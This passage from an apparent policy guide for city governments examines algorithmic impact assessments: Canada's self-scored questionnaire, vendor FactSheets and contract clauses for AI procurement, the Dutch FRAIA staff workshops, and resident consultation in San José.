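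The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it the same. It planned to close cases where the model predicted no change, so that officers could concentrate on the others. The model handles only terminated or dormant claims.

The result was Level I, with a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which appears to match an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* with a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. On that scale, the department had 24% of the risk points and 63% of the mitigation points. Its mitigation score was too low for the deduction, but its raw impact score was already low enough for Level I.

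Eighteen of the 30 points came from the questions about data. The department got four points for using personal information, four for combining several sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. It rated the effects on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point per question.

The workload model scored 30 points and Level II began at 32, so one different answer could have changed the result. The department answered "No" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. In another of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, also for an Employment Insurance backlog, the answer to that question was "Yes", which added three points. Those points would have moved the workload model to Level II, and the department would then have needed a peer reviewer and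 a public notice.

A reviewer would have had plenty to ask about:

- The department got four risk points because the system connects to other IT systems. It also got a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other system.
- It described the automation as partial, with the system supporting an officer. But it also wrote that agents make random spot checks of the claims with no expected change, which suggests that no officer looks at most of them before they close.
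- It gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog in answer to six different questions, including why the effects on people's rights would be small.
- It gave the model an accuracy rate of 90% for claims where the benefit stays the same. This could mean that the model finds nine in ten of the claims where nothing changes, or that nine in ten of the claims it labels this way are labelled correctly. Only the second figure would show how often the department closes a case it should have kept open.

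Level I may still be a fair rating. The claims are old, the spot checks should reveal some mistakes, and officers who spend less time on pointless recalculations can sooner reach people who are owed money. The department was also open about the worst case, in which somebody entitled to a higher benefit is wrongly classified as "no change".

The safeguard for that person is weak, though. Officers will recalculate if the claimant asks about the file, but at Level I the department doesn't have to tell claimants that it uses a model, and those who don't know a model closed their case have little reason to ask.

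### Self-scoring and unknown answers

The workload model shows the main weakness of self-scoring. The department that wants a system also answers the questions about its risk, and those answers determine whether an outsider will check them. A peer reviewer may notice if a department scores a Level III system at Level II, but the directive requires no reviewer if the department scores a Level II system at Level I.

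The Secretariat oversees compliance, and its staff help departments with their answers, but departments don't have to work with them. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, acknowledged that the quality of published assessments varied but said it had improved over five years. IT departments often ran the early assessments, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to do so. The Secretariat now recommends a team from several disciplines.

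Publication gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes, but they can learn little from a score alone. Kaye describes an immigration lawyer, William Tao, who was surprised to find a more detailed analysis published with the assessment of a tool that sorts work permit applications. The analysis examined how the tool dealt with applicants by sex and age. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises people. A city could require departments to publish this kind of supporting analysis with the score.

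The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that isn't sure it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. It is harder to defend for risk questions, because a department that knows less about a system will give it a lower risk score.

The employment department, for example, would have lost 12 of its 30 points if it had not known whether its model used personal information, combined several sources or connected to other systems. An agency will usually know these things about a model it built itself, but it may not if it bought the model from a secretive vendor, and the vendor's secrecy would then lower the score.

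The Secretariat's page gives no reason for the instruction. One possible defence is that a department knows little at the start of a project, so choosing the highest option would push nearly every new system into Level III or IV. The department should replace its guesses with facts when it completes the second questionnaire, just before launch. This works only if it has learned the facts by then, and the instruction also applies to the second questionnaire. San José's rule of thumb is safer because its privacy officer chooses the higher level when the risk is unclear.

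Another problem is that, because the points are added up, a system that could do very serious harm can still get a moderate total. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. To reach Level III, it would need another 25 points from the other four areas, which cover such things as the number of data sources and whether the algorithm is hard to explain.

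Simple tools are the most likely to score low despite serious harm. The benefits officer's spreadsheet uses little data and has a formula anybody can read, so it would score low in several areas even if it cost people a month's rent. The scoring method has no rule that lets one very serious answer raise the level by itself, but a city could add one, for instance by placing any system that can stop somebody's income at Level III or higher.

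### The revision of 2025

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reviews the directive every two years, and the latest revision, in 2025, addressed some of these weaknesses. The proposals in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to help departments carry out the directive, to protect the people affected, and to assess impacts more thoroughly.

To "increase and verify departmental compliance", the Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each assessment before publication, and its current instructions require this approval. It also proposed that departments submit a signed summary before launch, confirming that their use of the system is fair, effective and transparent. A signature gives the public a named official to hold responsible for a score, though it doesn't make the score correct.

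The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrule the system, and to use these records to correct problems. It also proposes removing the duty to release government-owned source code, which would reduce transparency. The Secretariat's reason is that no other federal source code has to be released any more.

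The questionnaire grew from 51 risk questions to 65 and from 34 mitigation questions to 41. Questions about the system as a whole used to carry no points and now carry up to 17. The maximum score for consultation rose from 2 to 10. Raw scores from different versions are not comparable because the overall maximum rose from 126 to 169. A score of 30 was close to the top of Level I on the old scale but is only 18% of the new maximum.

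Some of the new questions are also more specific. The old version asked whether clients were "particularly vulnerable", and the employment department answered "No" about people claiming unemployment benefits. The version in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) asks whether the service reaches groups that face discrimination or disadvantage, which ones they are, and how the department will prevent harm to them. It also asks:

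- whether any of the system's variables could stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for race
- whether the department consulted the people the system will affect most
- how seriously the system could affect people it wrongly includes or overlooks

The last of these questions goes straight to the workload model's worst case, somebody whose higher benefit the department never calculates.

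The new version also lets departments answer "unsure" or "unknown" to a few questions, including whether the training data is biased, and requires them to explain why. This is an improvement, because readers can see what the department doesn't know. But if "unsure" scores fewer points than admitting to biased data, a department still has a reason not to check for bias. The 2026 edition of the Secretariat's page still includes the general instruction to choose the lowest score.

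### Reusing the tool in a city

A city can use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* as it is or modify it, because the code is available under the MIT License, which allows both if the city keeps the licence notice. The answers stay on the user's own computer, so a city can try the questionnaire on a real system without sending the Canadian government any information. OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019), an entry in the OECD's collection of tools for governments, describes the questionnaire as suitable for use elsewhere.

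Changing the scoring takes little technical skill. According to the Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, the project's code repository, the questions and answers are in a single text file, and each answer's label ends with its points. Changing "item1-3" to "item1-5" raises that answer from three points to five. A city could add an "unknown" option to every risk question and give it as many points as the worst answer. If the city adds questions or raises a question's highest score, it must also recalculate the maximum total, or the percentage bands will be wrong.

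A city would need to rewrite the questions about federal security classifications and federal privacy records, because it has neither. It would also have to decide who replaces the federal officials mentioned in the duties at each level. For example, the council could take the Treasury Board's role at Level IV.

The older version's web page gives a minimum completion time of 35 minutes, which is plausible for about 80 questions if all the answers are at hand. Finding the answers takes much longer, and the Secretariat expects departments to have documents that support them. If a city buys its software, the vendor may be the only one who can answer many of the questions about the algorithm and the data, two areas that together carry 70 of the 169 points.

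## Getting the facts from the vendor

Most cities buy their AI systems rather than build them. A benefits department can describe its own claimants and appeals process, but usually only the vendor can say which past claims its fraud-ranking system was trained on and how often the system is wrong.

Public bodies often never find out how the systems they use work. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, cite an earlier analysis of records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that the agencies consistently did not know what data their systems had learned from or what information the systems used to reach a decision. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, report that Arkansas could not explain the details of a model that determined people's Medicaid benefits, and that an Idaho agency refused to disclose its benefits formula, claiming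 that it was a vendor's trade secret.

Getting the facts from a vendor is harder with AI than with ordinary software. A developer writes the rules of a conventional program and can usually explain them. A machine learning system derives its rules from data, and even its developers may be unable to follow them, as Eslami, Heidari and colleagues point out in *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (2025). A city that wants to know how such a system behaves therefore needs test results as well as a manual.

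### The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

When San José's staff asked companies about privacy and data use, the companies were hesitant to answer. Other governments had the same experience, and in November 2023 about 50 agencies held the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. Vendors can ignore questions from one city more easily than questions from several hundred. StateScoop reported that by April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in 900 public agencies, and that San José planned to turn it into an independent non-profit.

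The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form with 23 open-ended questions for the vendor. The questions cover how the vendor trained the system, whether it had the right to use the training data, how it tested the system, how well the system performs, what biases the system has and when it performs poorly. They also cover whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can read the study.

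More than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet, according to Kuehnert and colleagues. Agencies request it at different points. San José asks for it during its AI Review, after a department has applied to buy a system. Other agencies can make it a purchasing requirement or ask for it while they are still researching the market. Vendors also have to submit one to join the coalition, which keeps a public registry of completed forms. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, not that the answers are accurate, so an entry in the registry is not an endorsement.

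### What vendors wrote in 39 FactSheets

Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored them separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, where one means little or no relevant information and three means specific, substantial information. They then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

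Vendors were best at describing what their product is for, though only 16 of the 39 FactSheets got three points for that. On training data, 22 got one point and 10 got two. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Another, whose tool reviews building permits, had used old project files from municipal permitting departments but did not name the municipalities, so a city could not tell whether the projects resembled its own.

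The answers about performance were no better. Twenty-one FactSheets reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. The other 18 FactSheets gave some results, but none explained the testing well enough to earn three points. For example, one chatbot vendor reported a precision of 79.5 percent without saying how it had tested this. Another vendor answered the performance question by claiming that its product cut the time staff spend writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is useful to a city, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

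The interviews suggest several reasons for the gaps. Vendors fear that competitors will obtain their answers through public records requests, and small firms with little legal support worry about this most. They have grounds for concern, since one version of the GovAI Coalition's form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warns that the information may become public. Some vendors regard their methods as their main advantage over rivals. Others can't answer because they built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data that company used.

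The public registry also encourages vendors to treat the form as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and another promised in its FactSheet to "revolutionize government operations". Some buyers don't mind, including a finance specialist in a small city who told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to hear how the product would solve the problem.

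The sample is small and made up of companies that chose to take part, so vendors in general may disclose even less. The scores also don't show what these companies would tell a buyer in private with a sale at stake. If publicity is the main obstacle, a city could ask for a short public FactSheet and a fuller confidential one, as far as its public records law allows. But confidentiality won't help if the vendor has never compared its results across groups.

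Kuehnert and colleagues want cities to keep the form, but argue that it works best as the start of a conversation, in which a vague answer helps the buyer see what to ask next. One agency employee said that a vendor had done its best with the form because the vendor felt safe and knew the form wasn't a "gotcha". The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and advise cities not to use FactSheets as a technical evaluation.

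This is a reasonable defence, but it relies on what interviewees said. The study did not measure whether follow-up conversations produced the missing numbers. The buyer also has to know what to ask, and the city employees Eslami and colleagues interviewed described a lack of expertise about the risks of AI.

### Following up on "90% accuracy"

One vendor in the study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose the company selling the fraud ranking gave the same kind of answer. Even a very poor system could achieve that number.

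Imagine a test on 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. The system flags 400 of the fraudulent claims and 900 of the honest ones. It made 1,000 mistakes (900 false alarms and 100 missed frauds), so it is 90% accurate. But 69% of the 1,300 claims it flagged were honest, and a system that flagged no claims would have been 95% accurate.

Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. If single parents made 2,000 of the 9,500 honest claims and received 500 of the 900 false alarms, the system would have wrongly flagged 25% of their honest claims and about 5% of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy would still be 90%.

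The department could send the vendor these questions:

| Subject | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Which claims did you test on, from which places and years? Did you also use any of them for training? | A model tends to do better on cases it has already seen |
| Correct answers | How did you decide which claims were really fraudulent? | Often only investigated claims have a known outcome, and earlier investigators chose those claims |
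| Metric | How many honest claims did the system flag, how many frauds did it miss, and what score counted as a flag? | The two kinds of mistake harm different people, and a lower cut-off trades one for the other |
| Groups | What are these counts for each sex, ethnic group and age group, for disabled people and for single parents? | An average can hide a group with many false alarms |
| Conditions of use | What happens when a claim has missing information, or after the benefit rules change? | The city's claims may be messier than the test data |
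| Evidence | Who ran the test, when, and on which version? May we read the report? | The vendor may have changed the model since |

Asking for counts is better than asking for percentages because staff can then calculate the rates themselves. Most of these questions are just more specific versions of the FactSheet's own, so a vendor has little reason to call them unusual.

A vendor that says it can't break down its results by group may be telling the truth, since it may have no data on claimants' race or family situation. If the city has that data, the city and the vendor can run the comparison together. A vendor that relies on another company's model can still name the model and test its own finished product. The department should record any unanswered question in the assessment and not repeat the vendor's 90% figure as a finding.

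### When the vendor will not answer

The city can demand the information in the contract, test the system itself, hire an outside evaluator or refuse to buy.

In July 2026, Everett, Washington, approved a two-year, $460,000 agreement with Govstream for AI software that works with the city's permit system. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) requires the company to give the city, or anyone working on its behalf, the means to measure false positives and false negatives. The company must also provide evidence that it manages bias, explain where its training data came from, let staff override any output, and cooperate with an audit at no additional cost to the city. Under the City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms*, the city can have an AI feature switched off immediately and give the company 30 days to fix a problem. Failure to comply is a material breach, which generally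 allows a customer to end a contract and claim damages.

A city can adapt such clauses from existing models. The coalition has a template agreement, and Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, an online guide for public buyers, lists models from the European Union and Australia. The main drawback of these clauses is the time needed to negotiate them. According to the guide, unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A city that buys an off-the-shelf product may have to use the vendor's standard licence, in which case it can only check how far the licence meets its requirements.

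Contract clauses also tend to produce the facts after the city has signed, too late to influence the purchase. Everett's performance clause lets the city measure errors but sets no maximum error rate. Payment terms can help with the timing. San Francisco's *City's Proposed Agreement Terms* entitle a contractor to payment only after the city has approved its services. A city with a similar rule could require satisfactory test results, broken down by group, before approving the services.

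Governments have made little use of this power so far. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. The last figure is about 90 provisions, so more than half of the contracts must have had none.

A buyer has much less leverage after signing, and state AI contracts in a national dataset lasted seven years on average. Kim and Kesari recommend shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal". Over four in five contracts in the dataset came through a cooperative scheme, in which one state negotiates terms that other governments can adopt. A city that joins such a contract saves time but also takes on any gaps in the terms the first buyer negotiated.

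The city can avoid relying on the vendor's figures by testing the system on its own data before committing to a full purchase. The department could use the system to rank past claims whose outcomes it knows and count the mistakes. It could also rank new claims without showing investigators the results, so that nobody faces an investigation because of an untested system.

Both kinds of test take staff time and suitable data, and the department has to protect claimants' privacy if the vendor sees their files. Even for permits, the City of Everett's work plan includes access to the permit system and historical files. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) encourages pilots but reminds buyers to budget for preparing data and for moving from a pilot to full use. Error rates are also hard to estimate for small groups. If the department tests 200 honest claims from single parents and the system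 flags 20, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 7% and 15%.

An outside evaluator can supply the expertise the city lacks, and a vendor may be more willing to show its methods to an expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement than to put them in a public form. The city has to pay the evaluator and wait for the report, although several cities considering the same product could share the cost. The evaluator will usually need the vendor's cooperation, so it helps to have a clause like Everett's that covers people working on the city's behalf. A vendor's security certificate can't replace the evaluation, because it does not show whether the model is biased.

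If the city refuses to buy, it loses whatever the system would have saved, still has its backlog of claims and has to search for another product. Strict demands may also drive away small vendors that can't afford extensive testing. Departments might get around a refusal by buying a cheaper product, since Eslami and colleagues found that cities lacked clear accountability for purchases below the cost thresholds in their rules.

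A city might reasonably accept some gaps for a permit chatbot and correct mistakes as they come up, but it should not do so for a fraud ranking. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS and wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. Kim and Kesari report that the contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits, and that the system's false-positive rate was 93%. If, as seems likely, this means that 93% of the accusations were wrong, an official who rechecked 50 of them by hand would probably have found more than 40 mistakes. A class action over the system ended in a $20 million settlement.

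## Running the discussions with staff and residents

Even if the vendor answers every question and a test shows how many honest claims the fraud ranking flags, the benefits department still has to decide whether that number is acceptable, what investigators should do with a flagged claim, and whether it needs a ranking at all. People have to talk these questions through, and governments have tested two ways of organising the conversation. In the Netherlands, officials from different professions work through a long questionnaire together. In San José, city staff and outside researchers asked residents what worried them about a camera project.

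### The Dutch staff workshop

The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) is a questionnaire that a team of officials discusses and answers together, ideally before their organisation starts using an algorithm. Utrecht University developed it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. Gerards, Muis and colleagues published a second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, in February 2026, after streamlining it in response to users' feedback and aligning it with Article 27 of the EU's AI Act.

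Besides AI, the FRAIA suits simpler algorithms that have direct legal consequences for people or influence how the government categorises them, so the benefits officer's spreadsheet would qualify. For rule-based algorithms like this one, the team has to explain where the rules came from and what assumptions they contain, which a claimant whom the formula flagged for a missed appointment would probably also want to know.

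The questionnaire has four parts and a closing discussion:

| Part | What the team discusses | Example for the fraud ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | The problem, the goal, public values, the legal basis and who is responsible | What problem would the ranking solve, and how could the department stop using it later? |
| 2. What? | The type of algorithm, its data, accuracy, bias and security | How accurate does the ranking have to be before the department uses it? |
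| 3. How? | Use in practice, the role of staff, communication, monitoring and effects on people | What does an investigator do with a high score? |
| 4. Fundamental rights | Which rights the algorithm affects, how seriously, and whether the goal justifies this | Could the department find as much fraud in a less harmful way? |
| Closing | The balance of interests, advice, action points and remaining risks | Should the department go ahead, and on what conditions? |

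The team starts with the purpose because nobody can judge whether an intrusion is proportionate without knowing what it is for. General-purpose chatbots are therefore hard to assess, since people can use them for almost anything. The team should first agree on specific uses, such as answering questions about building permits, and then discuss how to prevent other uses.

If the harm to people's rights outweighs the benefits, the team looks for mitigation measures or alternatives and goes through the questions again. It then writes its advice, which it can submit to the responsible official or politician for approval. That person also decides whether to accept any remaining risks. The team therefore doesn't make the final decision, but its members usually work for the same organisation as the person who does.

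### Who has to be in the room

The team needs at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer who can research fundamental rights. Gerards and colleagues recommend four to seven participants, meeting in person. Their guidance document, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), adds that at least two people should understand the technology well enough to question it, so that the team doesn't depend on one person's account. Other participants could include someone who knows the field (here, a fraud investigator), the company that developed the algorithm, and representatives of residents or interest groups.

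The team also needs a moderator with no stake in the outcome. Outside moderators in the Dutch pilots felt free to ask basic questions about what participants took for granted and to end unproductive discussions, and they had no reason to agree with the group. If the manager of the fraud-ranking project led the discussion, they would be tempted to rush through the question of whether the department needs the ranking.

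One participant types the answers on a shared screen, and the group agrees on each one before moving on. If nobody can answer a question, the team records an action point and the name of the person who will deal with it. Gerards and colleagues suggest this timetable:

1. Spend two hours on parts 1 and 2.
2. Spend two hours on part 3 and the opening questions of part 4.
3. Give the lawyer time to research the rights involved.
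4. Spend one hour on the rest of part 4 and the closing discussion.

The guidance document recommends leaving one or two weeks between sessions. In the pilots, some organisations waited more than a month, and participants could forget what they had discussed. Others held all the sessions in a single week, which left little time for reflection.

With seven participants and a moderator, five hours of meetings take up 40 working hours, or about one person's week. This doesn't include the lawyer's research, collecting documents or finding a date. A city without a suitable moderator has to hire one or borrow one from another department. It may also have to pay the vendor, since several developers in the pilots found the process very time-consuming and wanted to charge their clients for it. A city can avoid an argument by including the vendor's attendance in the contract.

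### What happened in the 15 pilots

In 2023, the interior ministry paid for outside supervisors to help organisations try the FRAIA. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes the 15 pilots that followed. Eight took place in municipalities, including two in The Hague. The others involved bodies such as the tax administration, the military police and two provinces.

The ministry had planned to work only with municipalities, but too few applied, and it struggled to fill the places even after inviting other organisations. Some organisations had never thought much about evaluating algorithms, and others had no staff available until 2024. Some wanted to take part but couldn't tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm or affected anyone's rights. Participants therefore asked for a short preliminary scan to show whether a system needs the full process. San José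 uses a brief risk screening for a similar purpose.

Sessions had between three and twenty participants. In some of the larger groups, a few people did most of the talking while others wondered why they were there. One participant had "been told to attend" without understanding why. But when an organisation invited only the people who could answer the questions, nobody was there to challenge the answers. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight participants on average, though they disagreed about the ideal number.

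Five hours was enough for many of the pilots, but not for all. Supervisors from Rijks ICT Gilde, the government's own IT service, found that teams often had time to discuss data quality or performance only in the abstract. Those from Utrecht University thought each organisation was responsible for investigating these matters after the sessions. For the fraud ranking, the department should therefore have the error rates for each group before the team reaches part 2, because a discussion of bias without them would be mostly guesswork.

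Participants who had doubted the value of the sessions changed their minds afterwards. They liked hearing how lawyers, technical staff and managers saw the same system, and one wrote that the FRAIA had "brought things to light that an organisation needs to take action on". They also found the process long and some of the questions unclear or irrelevant. Most thought it overlapped too much with the privacy assessment they already had to do.

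Another concern was that some organisations treat the FRAIA as a condition for launching an algorithm, which gives staff a reason to write whatever will get the algorithm approved. Straatman and colleagues argue that an organisation has reason to change or stop an algorithm if the team finds that it harms people's rights disproportionately, but that a favourable result doesn't mean the organisation should go ahead.

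None of the 15 pilots is known to have led an organisation to change or drop its algorithm. Straatman and colleagues report that some teams found ethical problems serious enough to take the case back to the people responsible, but they don't report what those people decided. Some changes may have gone unrecorded, because the evaluation focused on the process and Utrecht's supervisors normally didn't have access to the completed questionnaires.

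The favourable feedback also calls for some caution. The organisations volunteered and chose their own algorithms, so they were less likely to test a controversial one. Almost all chose an algorithm they had already developed or were already using.

### What teams wrote down

In a later study for the interior ministry, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) evaluated ten completed assessments, all of which used the first version of the FRAIA. They graded 570 answers on whether each addressed the question and gave reasons, but couldn't check whether the answers were true. The ministry had invited dozens of organisations, but only five supplied documents, and these may have been the ones most confident in their work.

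Four of the ten assessments were of high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. When asked how open they could be about how the algorithm worked, several teams wrote only that they could be very open. In three assessments, the researchers couldn't work out what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve.

Teams had particular trouble with part 4, where 35% of the answers were incomplete. Many teams didn't examine alternatives or ways to reduce the harm, so they couldn't show that the algorithm was necessary. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford advice from an outside specialist. Hiring a moderator did not reliably lead to better answers, because most moderators dealt with the process and not the content. If a city can pay for only one outsider, it might do better to find a moderator among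 its own staff and spend the money on a lawyer.

Completing the FRAIA took from one week to a year and a half. All five organisations said it had helped them start an ethical discussion that they had not had before, or had had much less. Blijden and colleagues therefore warn that a useful conversation can produce a poor document. That may be true, but residents and council members did not take part in these discussions and have only the document to go by.

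The researchers also asked whether any organisation had ever concluded from a FRAIA that it could not use an algorithm. Their published findings don't include the answers.

### Still not compulsory in the Netherlands

In 2022, the Dutch House of Representatives asked the government to make the FRAIA compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The government has been slow to act. Its position in December 2025 was that public bodies are responsible for assessing their own algorithms, according to a letter from the interior ministry to the Senate (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, 2025).

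Central government bodies agreed in 2022 to assess the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, using the FRAIA or something similar. The ministry only recommends this for everyone else, including cities. The letter included a promise to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether the government would make such assessments more binding for certain types of algorithm.

Meanwhile, the government has focused on transparency and practical help. Central government bodies must add their risk-selection algorithms, which include fraud rankings, to the national algorithm register by the end of 2026, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) is also developing an online version of the FRAIA, which it hopes to combine with the privacy assessment to avoid duplicate work,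 according to its *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*.

Until the European requirement takes effect in December 2027, a Dutch city that introduces a fraud ranking can skip the FRAIA but must still complete the privacy assessment.

### Sessions with residents

Blijden and colleagues found that when teams had to describe an algorithm's effects on citizens, they often described its effects on their own organisation instead. Better moderation of staff workshops is unlikely to fix this. Some organisations wanted to involve the people affected but didn't know how.

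Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, which the institute published with the GovAI Coalition in May 2026, is a set of instructions and templates for doing this. It is the result of 18 months of trials and is for city staff who have no large technical team. It identifies six phases of a project in which a city can consult residents, and advises starting as early as possible:

| Phase | What consultation can do |
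|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Help decide what the city needs, before it has chosen a system |
| Request for information from vendors | Suggest questions for vendors and ways to compare their products |
| Pilot | Gather feedback and find faults while the system is on trial |
| Pilot assessment | Help judge the results of the trial |
| Deployment | Inform residents and prepare them to take part in later decisions |
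| Crisis response | Let the city hear different views after a public outcry |

In any of these phases, the work follows the same steps:

1. Staff identify the groups that the system is most likely to affect, and contact community organisations that work with them.
2. Each group attends a 90-minute introduction to AI, part lecture and part discussion, so that people have some shared knowledge before they talk about a particular system.
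3. In a second session, staff present the system for at least ten minutes and then spend an hour discussing residents' hopes, expectations and concerns. With time for people to arrive and settle in, the city should allow 90 minutes for this session too.
4. Staff use a template to analyse what they heard.
5. They write a report, for which there is a short and a long template, publish it and send it to the communities that took part.

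The slides, scripts and consent forms are available in English and Spanish. A city can adapt them for free, as long as it doesn't use them commercially and shares its version under the same licence.

Data & Society advises cities to give participants gift cards and to pay community organisations an honorarium. The city also needs trained interpreters, childcare, snacks and a room that disabled people can reach. After the sessions, residents need somebody to contact with further questions.

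The toolkit doesn't suggest amounts, so each city has to set its own. Suppose the benefits department works with four community organisations, each of which brings 15 people to both sessions. That makes eight sessions, or 12 hours of meetings. If each person receives a $50 gift card per session and each organisation receives $1,500, the payments total $12,000. Interpreters, childcare, food and staff time are extra. The payments alone would be less than 3% of the price of Everett's permit software, but they could be hard to justify for a tool that costs $5,000.

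Conversations with residents can't replace tests, because single parents could not have known from experience that the fraud ranking wrongly flagged their group far more often than other claimants. They could, however, explain that an investigator's letter is easy to miss after a move, or that an interview at three o'clock clashes with the end of the school day. The department could then change its procedure even if the software stayed the same.

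A city that uses both methods should therefore hold the residents' sessions before its staff reach part 4 of the FRAIA. The team would then have a list of concerns from the people whose rights it is discussing. The Dutch guidance allows this, since residents' representatives can contribute without attending the staff workshop.

### San José's street cameras

In July 2023, San José's city council told staff to find out whether software that recognises objects in images could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle, which drove periodically through council District 10. Companies used the images to train their software to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegally dumped rubbish. They also trained it to detect tents and vehicles that people were living in.

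The city's digital privacy office expected objections and had arranged an impact assessment with Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents told the lab they feared the city would use the system to punish people for living in vehicles or tents, not to help them find housing. They asked whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people with services. They also talked about high rents, long waiting lists for shelters and the lack of mental health support, and asked whether the city was doing enough about the causes of homelessness.

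Most of the participants who raised concerns worked for immigrant rights. The city itself contacted organisations that represent homeless people. People living in cars had more to lose from the project than almost anyone else in San José, but were among the hardest to bring to a 90-minute meeting.

In 2024, while the assessment was still under way, The Guardian ran a front-page article about the cameras. The reporter, Todd Feathers, called the project the country's first attempt at automated surveillance of homelessness. The public reacted fiercely, and one campaign group called the project dystopian. City staff then told the news site SFGate that they would reassess it. The city dropped the aim of detecting tents and lived-in vehicles and narrowed the project to road safety.

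Young and Kneese credit the press with much of the pressure that led to this change. They write that the article raised many of the same concerns as the residents had, but did more to draw public attention to them and get the city to respond. They give the assessment a smaller share of the credit, because residents had named road safety as a priority during the sessions and the city later chose it as the project's new aim.

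This judgement is fairly credible because researchers who develop impact assessments have little to gain from concluding that a newspaper article worked better. Still, nobody can know what the city would have done without the article, since it came out before the assessment was finished. Staff had always intended to use the residents' comments before deciding whether to adopt the technology more widely, so they might have narrowed the project anyway. Without the assessment, the city might also have responded to the article with only a press release.

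The change also came too late to prevent some of what residents feared. The companies had already used images of San José's streets to train their software to recognise tents and lived-in vehicles, and changing the project's aim doesn't by itself undo that training. Residents could have objected to the training in advance if the city had consulted them before mounting the cameras.

Young and Kneese recommend that future assessors report directly to senior decision-makers and publish early findings. City staff told them that a public assessment, or an earlier one, could have answered some of the concerns in the article. But the people most at risk may not want to speak in public, so Young and Kneese also recommend separate sessions for them.

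Another suggestion is to brief journalists or advocacy groups, so that the findings are harder to ignore. This could backfire, because assessors usually depend on the city and its vendors for access to the system, and a department may refuse access if it expects press coverage.

### When the city has already decided

Consultation can make a decision look more legitimate than it is. Suppose the benefits department has already signed the contract for the fraud ranking when it invites single parents to a session. The parents can't stop the purchase, but the department can tell the council that it consulted them. A council member with doubts might then assume that the people affected had agreed.

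The Dutch experience suggests this worry is realistic. Officials told Blijden and colleagues that assessing an algorithm already in use felt like overdue maintenance. They found it hard to meaningfully discuss why they needed the algorithm, because they already had it.

The toolkit recommends consulting early, while the city is still defining the problem. Data & Society still sees some value in late consultation, because it teaches residents about the technology and prepares local organisations for the next decision. Young and Kneese add that hearing from residents makes city staff more sensitive to their concerns, and that the time an assessment takes gives staff a chance to reconsider. Cancelling the sessions would not undo a bad contract, and residents would lose a written record of their objections that a journalist or council member could use later.

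This is a good defence of consultation during a pilot, provided the city is willing to end the pilot. It is much less convincing in a crisis, when the city has an interest in calming people down and residents have good reason to suspect that this is the purpose of the meeting.

A department can make its intentions easier to check by publishing a one-page statement before the first session. It should list the decisions still open, whether not using the system is an option, who will decide, and the date by which the department will respond in writing to each concern. If no decisions are open, the department should call the event an information meeting and not count it as consultation in its assessment. A permanent body such as Seattle's community working group can then check whether the department kept its promises, which is difficult for residents who met only twice.

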